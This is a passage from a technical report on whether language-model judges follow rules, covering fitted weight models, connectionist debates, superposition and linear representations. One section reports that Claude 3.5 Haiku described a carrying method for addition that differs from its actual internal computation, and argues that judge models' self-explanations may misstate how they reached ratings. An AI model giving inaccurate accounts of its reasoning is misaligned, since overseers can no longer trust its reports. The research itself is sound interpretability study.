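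This is good evidence that a language model can pass Davies's test for a simple fact, although Budding calls the evidence preliminary and says it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical pathways. The test is harder to pass for the barrier rule. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower usually name it, but "the bus has stopped" and "no surgeon in the state accepts it" have little in common except their consequence for a patient. The vectors the model looks up for each token can't group these phrases together, so if a judge model treats them alike, its later layers must extract what they share.

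### Two judges with the same record

The difference between fitting and guiding is easiest to see with two imaginary judges. Both read a passage and assign it a number from 0 to 1 for affordability and another for availability. The adding judge then uses a formula:

rating = 1 + 2 × affordability + 2 × availability

The remembering judge keeps a file of rated passages and gives each new passage the rating of the closest one. It treats the two numbers as coordinates to find which is closest. The file contains three passages. Passage A, about the free clinic, is at (1, 1) and is rated 5. Passage D, about the insurance that no surgeon accepts, is at (1, 0) and is rated 3. Passage E, "The operation costs a year's wages, and the last surgeon has left," is at (0, 0) and is rated 1. The formula gives the same three ratings, so the judges have agreed on every case so far.

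Some new passages would separate them:

| What the new passage describes | Affordability | Availability | Adding judge | Remembering judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance, a fair number of surgeons | 1 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5 (closest to A) |
| Full insurance, somewhat fewer surgeons | 1 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3 (closest to D) |
| Insurance that pays a fifth of the cost, plenty of surgeons | 0.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 (closest to A) |

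As surgeons become scarcer, the adding judge's rating falls gradually, while the remembering judge's stays at 5 and then drops straight to 3. The most useful test cases therefore move in small steps between known passages or lie far from all of them. Another passage about a free clinic open to everyone would not help distinguish the two judges.

As the file grows, new cases become less useful for telling the two judges apart. If it held thousands of passages rated by the formula, the remembering judge's ratings would be practically indistinguishable from the adding judge's. An intervention would still separate them. If someone halves the adding judge's weight for affordability, A's rating drops from 5 to 4, D's drops from 3 to 2, and every other passage's rating drops in proportion to its affordability. If someone changes the remembering judge's stored rating for D from 3 to 1, the ratings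 of D and its closest neighbors change, but A's does not. Budding draws the same contrast for networks, where changing a common cause affects all the answers that depend on it, while changing a memorized pair affects only that pair.

However, the remembering judge's method of measuring distance is also a component that contributes to every verdict. If the method ignored affordability, many ratings could change at once. By Davies's test, this judge has tacit knowledge of a rule, but the rule is "rate a passage like the closest known one". Finding a component that affects many verdicts therefore doesn't show that a judge adds up criteria. A researcher also has to find out what the component calculates.

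### Weights fitted to human experts

Researchers can find weights that reproduce a judge's verdicts without knowing anything about the process behind them. The idea is older than computers. Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, suggested in 1923 that linear models could reveal what was on a corn judge's mind. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out a general method. The judge receives many cases, each described by the same k numbers, and gives an overall judgment J of each one. Regression then finds the weights that best predict the judgments:

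J ≈ A(1) · X(1) + A(2) · X(2) + … + A(k) · X(k)

Here X(1) to X(k) are the numbers that describe the case, and A(1) to A(k) are the fitted weights. Hoffman called such a model *paramorphic*, which means it can simulate the judgments even if nothing in the judge's mind corresponds to a weighted sum.

The psychologist Paul Meehl had data on which this method seemed likely to fail. He had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, so a sum that treated each score separately should have done badly.

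Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings. On average, the resulting model had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings of the psychologist it was based on. Goldberg then compared both with the patients' diagnoses:

| | Correlation of the ratings with the diagnosis | Correlation of the fitted model with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
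| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The typical model did slightly better than the person whose ratings it imitated. Goldberg attributed this to the model always giving the same answer to the same profile, while people get tired, bored or distracted. The second row supports his explanation, because the model had no advantage when averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the random error.

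Meehl argued in a 1954 book that statistical formulas with weights fitted to actual outcomes predict better than clinicians. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed later research and found that even models fitted to judges' predictions usually predicted better than the judges themselves. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights, keeping only whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction. In one study, graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models fitted to their predictions reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60.

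Weighted sums with quite different weights often give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated measures, each with a variance of 1, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y each have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. When a weighted sum predicts a judge's ratings well, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge uses those weights.

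A more basic problem with the weights is that regression can give a large one to a measure the judge never saw. In Hoffman's example, one measure has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgments, a second has none, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.566, whether or not the judge saw the second measure. Hoffman proposed a different index of relative importance, which in this example is 1 for the first measure and 0 for the second.

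A fitted model can still reveal something useful about a judge's behavior. The review *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The model fitted to a typical expert's ratings matched them closely but correlated only weakly with actual yield, and it showed that the experts gave too much weight to ear length. But even a model that predicts judgments well may not be the best description of them. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of Meehl's data, found that models that included the scatter of a patient's scores fitted the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model did.

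### Weights fitted to judge models

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to language models on a far larger scale. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and asked 21 judge models which response in each pair was better overall. In separate requests, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, which took 182.7 million requests.

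For each judge, they then fitted a logistic model:

P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w(1) · d(1) + … + w(87) · d(87))

Each d records which response the judge said had more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

In one of their pairs, both responses recommended a home workout, and 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found response A more insightful. Suppose that d is +1 if A has more of an attribute and −1 if B does, that b is 0, and that no other attribute matters. A judge with a weight of 1.2 for insight and 0.7 for specificity gets a total of 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, which gives A a probability of 0.62. A judge with the weights swapped gets −0.5, which gives A a probability of 0.38. These two judges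 prefer different responses even though they describe them in the same way.

When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes that Cao and colleagues could compare. This figure excludes two judges whose answers about attributes depended heavily on the order of the responses. With all 21 judges, it is 83.6%. Agreement was lower on some attributes that matter a great deal, and was only 64.2% for factual accuracy, so different weights only partly explain why judges disagree. But when two judges agreed on every attribute that could be compared, with at least 20 such attributes, they still preferred different responses 14.5% of the time.

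The fitted models predicted the judges' choices with an accuracy of about 0.82. A judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted separately on two halves of the data (reliability between 0.911 and 0.986), while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.609. The weights therefore capture something stable about each judge. But Cao and colleagues say the weights describe "the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". They add that a judge may weigh attributes differently depending on the question, or weigh them in combination, while the formula does neither.

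Another reason not to read the formula as a description of the network is that the judges assessed the attributes in separate requests. Nothing shows that a judge assesses specificity or insight when asked only for its overall choice, so the formula might combine 87 answers that the network never calculates when making that choice.

The researchers also fitted new weights to reference labels, such as people's recorded preferences, while leaving the judge models and their answers about attributes unchanged. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. A large part of the gain came from one source, where clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict, and without it the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. The reweighted verdicts are rule-based in the full sense, because a stated formula determines them. But the formula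 runs outside the network, so its success does not show that the network had been using a worse version of it.

Putting the criteria in the prompt had a less predictable effect on the weights. When Qwen3.5-4B received a rubric with six attributes that mattered for the reference labels, its accuracy rose from 63.79% to 66.83%. But the weights fitted to its new verdicts were slightly less similar than before to the target weights, which best described the labels. A formula based on the model's original answers about attributes also predicted its verdicts less well.

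### Can a network follow a rule?

Researchers disputed whether networks contain rules long before large language models existed. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Children often say "went" correctly at first, then start saying "goed" as they pick up the regular ending "-ed", and finally learn both the rule and its exceptions. The network went through the same stages. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that this kind of learning doesn't require a separate rule for regular verbs, because the same connections can store both the regular pattern and the exceptions.

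Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the model was far too simple as an account of language. They also objected that the proportion of regular verbs in its training data changed unnaturally, which helped produce the childlike stages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a later model by Plunkett and Marchman largely dealt with the training-data problem, though not to every critic's satisfaction, and the dispute remains unresolved. Forms like "goed" show that a learner has generalized beyond the verbs it has heard, but not whether one component adds "-ed" to every regular verb or many overlapping similarities produce the same effect. Davies's test concerns that distinction.

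Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that it can be useful to describe a network at two levels. At the lower level, the network satisfies many soft constraints at once, each of which pushes the result in some direction and can be outweighed by others. At the higher level, the result can look like the application of hard rules. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for every good feature of a health service, subtracts 6 if there is nobody to provide the care, and gives a low rating whenever the total is below zero. If passages mention at most five good features, a service without a provider never scores above −1, and an observer would conclude that the lack of a provider is a veto. But if a passage mentioned seven good features, the service would score +1 and avoid the low rating, whereas a real veto would hold however many good features the passage listed.

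On this view, exceptions should occur in unusual cases. The departures from the majority rule in TradeoffBench are compatible with this view, but also with a definite rule that depends on the order of the answers, so exceptions alone are not enough to decide between the two.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson went further, arguing that a system can have representations, and even combine them in structured ways, although no rule that refers only to those representations describes every step it takes. A judge of this kind would represent affordability and availability, but no formula using only those two, however complicated, would predict all its ratings. This comes closest to what people seem to mean when they say that a model judges holistically. It is hard to confirm that a model works this way, because there may be a rule that nobody has tried. The 18% of choices that the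 JudgeProfile formula got wrong could reflect such a process, a more complicated rule, or inconsistency.

The opposite claim, that a network does follow a definite procedure, is easier to support, because researchers can look for the procedure and interfere with it. One source of examples is *grokking*. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a network may memorize its training examples for a long time and then abruptly begin to answer new ones correctly, typically while its internal complexity decreases. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers and start again from zero after 112, like a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number through sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combined them with identities such as

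cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

where a and b are the two numbers and w is a frequency. Removing these frequencies from the network ruined its answers, while removing the others did not. One procedure therefore served all 12,769 pairs of numbers, which is what Davies's test requires, even though the waves extended over many units. A concept or quantity can be a distributed pattern and still take part in a rule. Researchers had in fact built networks in the 1980s that applied if–then rules to distributed patterns.

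Large language models can also learn procedures that work on any content. In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how models continue a pattern such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. Some attention heads in early layers convert the words into abstract variables that reflect only whether a word repeats another. Heads in the middle layers then predict which variable comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word this variable stands for. Interventions on the heads supported this account. Since the procedure does not depend on the particular words, it is much more like applying a symbolic rule than retrieving a similar example.

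These results refute the general claim that networks with distributed patterns cannot follow rules, but they do not show that judge models follow a rule when they rate access to healthcare, a task with no comparably simple solution. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a single model can contain compact general procedures alongside memorized fragments and crude shortcuts, and the useful question is which of these performs a given task. Finding out which of them produce a rating requires tracing how the model arrives at it, as Feldhus and colleagues have begun to do by searching for circuits in judge models.

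### Asking the model how it judged

It would be much easier to ask the model which method it used. Quine considered the same shortcut for grammar, asking native speakers which of two analyses of a sentence is the real one. He thought linguists couldn't tell what the speakers' answers meant, because they didn't yet know what would make an analysis the real one. Researchers have an advantage with a language model because they can compare its answer with its computation.

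In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answer to 36 + 59, and tested their findings by suppressing some of those features. The computation ran along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out that it had to end in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together, they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

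Both methods give 95, just as both of Quine's grammars allow the same sentences. Carrying the 1 fits the model's correct answers, but it did not guide this one. The model did use a definite procedure, but its explanation described a different one. The model's last-digit path would serve any sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, so the answers to those sums have the kind of common cause that Davies looked for.

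A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded it for getting sums right, whatever internal method it used, while its explanations follow those that people write, which describe carrying the 1. In this case, the model answered without writing out any steps. If a model writes out the steps first, it can read them when it produces the answer, and they may well contribute to it. One inaccurate explanation doesn't mean that every explanation is inaccurate, but it does show that a plausible account needs independent evidence, even if it leads to the correct answer.

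The same applies when a judge model gives passage D a 2 and writes that it considered the passage "holistically". People who grade essays often describe their work this way, so a model is likely to produce the word regardless of what its network calculated. The adding judge and the remembering judge could both use it. A more detailed answer would be no more reliable. A model might write that it gave availability three quarters of the weight and affordability one quarter, which would give D a 2, even if its network had reached that rating by comparing the passage with similar ones or by reacting to the word "no".

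## What a distributed representation is

*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the standard definition of a distributed representation. Each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. In a local representation, each item has its own unit.

A concept can meet one half of this definition but not the other. Suppose that ten units in a judge model respond to good access to healthcare and to nothing else. The concept is spread over many units, but the representation is still local, because each unit represents only that concept and nine of the ten are redundant.

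One network can use both local and distributed representations. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input is local, because it has one unit per letter for each position in the text. Its output is distributed, because each unit stands for a property of speech sounds. For the vowel in "we", the units for "front" and "tensed" are on and those for "nasal" and "stop" are off. Other sounds use the same units in different combinations.

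### How many items four units can hold

Four units that can only be on or off can represent four items if each unit stands for one item. For example, 1000 could stand for a clinic, 0100 for a doctor, 0010 for a hospital and 0001 for a surgeon. If any pattern can stand for an item, the same units can represent 16 items, because there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, including 0000. With 20 units, the first method can represent 20 items and the second 1,048,576.

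There are also schemes between these extremes. Suppose a network has to distinguish 16 kinds of health service, which differ in price (four levels) and distance (four levels):

| Scheme | What one unit stands for | Units needed | Units active for one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One combination, such as "free and an hour away" | 16 | 1 |
| Compositional | One price or one distance | 8 | 2 |
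| Dense | Nothing in particular | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The compositional scheme is an example of a sparse code, in which only a few units are active for any item. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, argues that the three schemes involve two different strategies rather than steps from less to more distributed. In the compositional scheme, all free services share a unit, so whatever the network learns about one can carry over to the others. In the dense scheme, a free clinic and a free hospital may share no active units, but the scheme needs half as many units. Four units can hold four features that combine freely, or sixteen items of which only one occurs at a time. Olah argues that a network gains generalization partly at the expense of capacity, and vice versa, although people sometimes credit distributed representations with large amounts of both.

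### What distribution brings and what it costs

Generalization follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a network predicts whether a place opens on Sundays by adding up the weights of its active units, and every weight starts at 0. A clinic activates units 1, 2 and 3, a doctor's office units 1, 2 and 4, and a hospital units 1, 2 and 5. The network first learns that the clinic opens on Sundays (a target of 1), which gives units 1, 2 and 3 a weight of one third each. It then learns that the doctor's office doesn't (a target of 0). If training continues until both predictions are exact, the weights of units 1 to 4 settle at 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4. The weight of unit 5 is still 0, so the network predicts 0.4 for the hospital, which wasn't in its training.

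| Place | Active units | Prediction after the clinic | Prediction after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Doctor's office | 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Hospital | 1, 2, 5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The network has learned nothing directly about hospitals, yet its prediction for them rises and then partly falls back. Hinton and colleagues describe the same effect with apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will expect gorillas to like them too, but will expect it less after learning that gibbons and orangutans don't. In a local scheme, the prediction for hospitals would stay at 0 unless the designer added a separate process to spread knowledge between units.

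The example works because the patterns overlap sensibly. In early demonstrations, researchers chose such patterns by hand. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to learn its own. The network learned facts about two family trees. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made no pair of people more similar than any other pair. Training produced internal patterns that explicitly represented features the facts had only implied.

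Distribution also protects against damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter strings to patterns of meaning through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words, without making it lose any word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word.

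Overlap causes interference, because similar patterns tend to have similar effects even when two similar items need different treatment. It is also hard to represent several things at once. Suppose a network has units for "insurance", "surgeon", "available" and "unavailable". Passage D, in which insurance covers an operation that no surgeon will do, activates all four. The reverse case, in which surgeons are available but no insurance pays, activates the same four, so the active units don't show which property belongs to which thing. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. A unit for each combination, such as "surgeon unavailable", would solve it, but 100 things and 100 properties would need 10,000 such units.

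### Stricter senses of the word

The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed the uses of the term in *What is the 'D' in 'PDP'* (1991), which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the name that Hinton's circle gave to its approach. In the weakest sense, a representation is *extended*, meaning that it uses many units, such as the ten devoted to access. A *coarse-coded* representation uses units that each respond to a wide range of items, and the overlap of these ranges identifies the item. Hinton and colleagues calculated that, for a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's range makes the code 32 times as accurate, provided that few features are present at once.

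Van Gelder thought that the term should also require that the same resources represent several contents, in which case the representations are *superposed*. Superposition comes in degrees, since the same units may represent two contents or two hundred. LibreTexts objects that superposition doesn't distinguish neural networks from older theories of the mind, because a traditional list of features also uses "has wings" for both robins and bats.

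Interpretability researchers use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Two features that share two neurons are superposed in van Gelder's sense but not in theirs. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense.

### Three features in two dimensions

Storing three features in two dimensions sounds impossible, but it works if the features rarely occur together. Take free care, chess openings and volcanic rock. The activations of two neurons define a point in a plane, and each feature has a direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

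free care = (1, 0)

chess openings = (−0.5, 0.87)

volcanic rock = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the products. A text about free care alone gives the activations (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for free care and −0.5 for both chess and rock. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, turns these readings into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

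If the text is about free care and chess, the activations are the sum of both directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects both features at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0. Such failures are rare if the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, a text with one of them has only a 2% chance of containing either of the others. Affordability and availability would suit this arrangement poorly, because passages about access often mention both. Passage A, whose clinic is free and open to anyone, would get half the correct reading on each.

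In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. The networks had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When a network had two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. When the features were active all the time and differed in importance, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never improved the reconstruction.

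Larger networks have far more room. In the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma 3's residual stream, two directions chosen at random typically have an inner product of about 0.014 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the plane. Small interferences can still add up when many features are active. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are common, important or need precision tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm.

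Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what their toy models implied for real networks. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, then found a convincing case in a language model. Each of three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

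### Distributed over which units?

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. Superposition makes them unavoidable, but Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that they can have other causes, including a simple rotation. Suppose two neurons carry two features, access and formality of tone:

neuron 1 = 0.6 × access − 0.8 × formality

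neuron 2 = 0.8 × access + 0.6 × formality

Both neurons respond to both features, so access is distributed by the 1986 definition. But 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 equals access exactly, because the formality terms cancel. Rotating the axes of the plane so that one runs along (0.6, 0.8) makes access a single number on that axis. The rotation changes only the coordinates that describe the network. Olah considers this kind of distribution trivial because it leaves the geometry of the features unchanged.

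Whether a concept is distributed depends on which units one counts. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* compares "distributed" to "moving", which also needs a frame of reference. Every neuron is a perfectly local representation of something, even if only of its own activity.

Individual coordinates are more likely to be meaningful in some parts of a network than in others. In the hidden part of an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Nothing similar favors individual coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate the entire stream, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get the same output. Almost any direction in 5,376 dimensions also has a nonzero component along almost every axis, so even a concept that is one simple direction would usually be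 spread over thousands of numbers. Such a spread in the residual stream therefore provides almost no evidence about how the model organizes the concept.

### Measuring how distributed a concept is

Researchers can measure how distributed a feature's representation is by counting the neurons a probe needs to detect it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find out what can be read from them. If one neuron is enough, the representation is nearly local. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models, limiting each probe to between 1 and 256 neurons. Individual neurons in the middle layers identified French text or a particular programming language very well, while early layers seemed to rely far more on superposition. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but with many exceptions.

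A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". Similarly, if a probe needed five neurons to identify good access, the model might have one neuron for each of the five dimensions of access that Penchansky and Thomas proposed. Each dimension would then have a local representation, even though access as a whole would not.

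Another measure is how much performance falls when researchers remove units, usually by setting them to zero or to their average. Removing a neuron that responded to French raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Both neurons identified French, but the larger model depended on its neuron much less.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used removal to show that Llama 3.1 8B needs only about 200 neurons to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". The model still strongly preferred the right form when the researchers set all other MLP neurons to their averages, and it lost almost all of that preference when they set only these 200 to their averages. For the same behavior in the same model, they needed about 100 times as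 many units when they counted the numbers that the MLP blocks add to the residual stream instead of the neurons inside the blocks.

The two measures can give different results for a single neuron, because a neuron can be an excellent indicator of a concept without being the only part of the network that represents it. In *TinyEmo* (2024), all 50 of the inputs that activated one neuron most strongly were examples of sadness, so it looked like a dedicated sadness neuron. But when the researchers shut down individual neurons, the others compensated and the network maintained its overall performance.

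Bereska and colleagues measure superposition for a layer as a whole. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into components, and calculate each component's share p(i) of the total activation. The effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p(i) · ln p(i)

Four components with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is only about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures how tightly features are packed into the layer, and a result above 1 indicates superposition. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the value peaked in the early MLP blocks, which fits the finding of Gurnee and colleagues about early layers. But the measure depends on how well the autoencoder finds the real features, and it doesn't measure how distributed any particular concept is.

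### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI reported the best-known case of a nearly local concept in a language model. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, with no information about which were favorable. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the text was positive or negative. A classifier that used only this unit labeled 92.3% of a set of movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for one that used all the units. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value, the network generated favorable or unfavorable reviews.

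Other networks spread sentiment across many units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) examined a network trained to classify sentiment, which divided the task among 256 units. Almost every unit indicated either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. In GPT-2 small, an early language model of the modern type, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found many neurons that write to the same sentiment direction in the residual stream. Some seem to handle reversals. One responds to "however" after something negative, and another to negative words after a contraction such as "don't". A judge model would need something similar to handle the "but" in passage D.

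In GPT-2 small, then, sentiment is spread over many neurons but lies mostly along one direction. Two recent experiments removed directions of this kind. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) deleted one direction for positive and negative feeling in three language models, which made sentiment harder to read from their activations. Deleting random directions did not have this effect.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the comparison. Removing seven emotion dimensions from two models lowered their accuracy on the sentiment of tweets by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than 1 point. But the emotion dimensions contained far more of the models' activity (4.66% and 8.10%, compared with 0.77% and 0.35%), so removing them disturbed the models much more. When the researchers scaled down the removal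 to match the random one, the extra loss was only 2.39 and 1.10 points. The emotion dimensions matter for sentiment, but most of the original gap came from the size of the disturbance.

### Does a distributed concept rule out rules?

Hinton and colleagues, who popularized distributed representations, didn't think that such representations excluded rules. They regarded distributed patterns as "one way of implementing" schemes such as production systems, which are sets of if–then rules that act on a memory. They wrote that it would be wrong to see the patterns as an alternative to such schemes. But they added that a network with distributed patterns can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, so a list of definite rules may describe the network only approximately.

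In *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985), Touretzky and Hinton had already built a production system of this kind. Its memory held triples of symbols, and its rules could contain a variable. In its format, a rule about access might read:

If memory contains (x, insured, yes) and (x, surgeon, none), add (x, access, poor).

An alphabet of 25 symbols gives 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 possible triples, but the memory had only 2,000 cells. Each cell responded to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples, so each triple activated about 28 cells (2,000 × 216 / 15,625). Two unrelated triples shared less than one cell on average. A triple counted as being in memory if nearly all of its cells were active.

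Each rule and each possible value of the variable x consisted of a group of 40 cells. To apply a rule, the network let these groups compete. Cells for the same rule supported each other and suppressed cells for other rules, until one rule, one value of x and two matching triples remained. A gate then opened, and the 40 cells of the winning rule switched memory cells on or off. No single cell contained a rule, and a few rule cells could fail at random without affecting the result.

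The system worked on small tests with about six rules and two to six triples in memory. Touretzky and Hinton designed its connections themselves, so it doesn't show that training would produce anything similar in a judge model. But like the network that learned clock arithmetic, it is a counterexample to the claim that distributed patterns and rules are incompatible.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accepted that thought has rule-like structure but doubted that neural networks could explain it. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind builds both thoughts from the same three parts. They argued that a network could learn one sentence without the other, unless it merely implemented a traditional symbol system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes two common replies. One reply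 is that the argument seems to prove too much, since the brain is itself a neural network. The other is that a programmer could also make a symbol system that handles only one of the sentences, so symbols alone don't guarantee the ability to understand both.

Smolensky answered with a construction, the *tensor product*, which also solves the binding problem. It combines two vectors by multiplying every number in one with every number in the other. Passage D and its mirror image show how this works. Let the properties and the things that have them be these vectors:

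available = (1, 1), unavailable = (1, −1)

insurance = (0.6, 0.8), surgeon = (0.8, −0.6)

The product of "available" and "insurance" is (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8), and the product of "unavailable" and "surgeon" is (0.8, −0.6, −0.8, 0.6). Their sum represents passage D:

D = (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4)

mirror image = (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, −1.4)

The two passages now have different patterns, although they involve the same four concepts. The network can also recover the parts of a pattern. To recover the status of insurance in passage D, it multiplies each half of the pattern by the insurance vector, (0.6, 0.8), and adds up the products, which gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1. The result, (1, 1), means "available". The same calculation with the surgeon vector, (0.8, −0.6), gives (1, −1), so the surgeon is unavailable. All four units help represent both facts. Recovery is exact here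 because the insurance and surgeon vectors are at right angles. The drawback is that combining a vector of n numbers with one of m numbers takes n × m units.

Smolensky thought that networks that only ran traditional rules would be as brittle as traditional programs. Van Gelder went further and argued in *Distributed Representation* (1989) that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones. One reason to think so is that a written sentence contains its words, whereas the vector for "available" doesn't appear anywhere in the pattern for passage D, (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4). Even if van Gelder is right that such a pattern is not a symbol, a network could still apply a definite procedure to it, extracting both facts and assigning the lowest rating whenever the surgeon is unavailable.

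Horgan and Tienson defended representations without rules. Kenneth Aizawa replied that one can always write exact rules for a network whose states have been given a meaning, which suggests that every such network follows rules of some kind. Marcello Guarini objected that such rules are irrelevant to a useful notion of rule following. In Quine's terms, Aizawa's construction guarantees that a rule fits the network, but not that the rule guides it.

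A local representation doesn't guarantee a rule for weighing criteria either. The remembering judge, which gives each passage the rating of the most similar stored passage, could have a separate unit for every stored passage. Its representation of those passages would then be completely local, but it would still never add a score for affordability to a score for availability.

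## Whether a concept is a direction among the activations

A pattern that extends over thousands of activations can still have a simple form. In GPT-2 small, for example, a single number, the extent of the residual stream along the sentiment direction, mostly captures how positive a text is. If a judge model represented access to healthcare in this way, there would be a fixed vector v and a constant b such that

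level of access ≈ v · h + b

Here h is the activation vector at some point in the network, and v · h is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in v and h. Passage A, about the free clinic, would give a high value, and passage B, about the distant doctor, a low one. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as such directions.

The idea grew out of work on word vectors in 2013. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. With GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, this kind of subtraction solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and counts 612 papers that had used the phrase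 by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

### Strong, weak and causal forms

The survey separates three versions of the hypothesis:

- In the *strong form*, every feature that a network uses is a direction.
- In the *weak form*, some features are directions.
- The *causal form* concerns pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". The differences within all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to the activations changes it.

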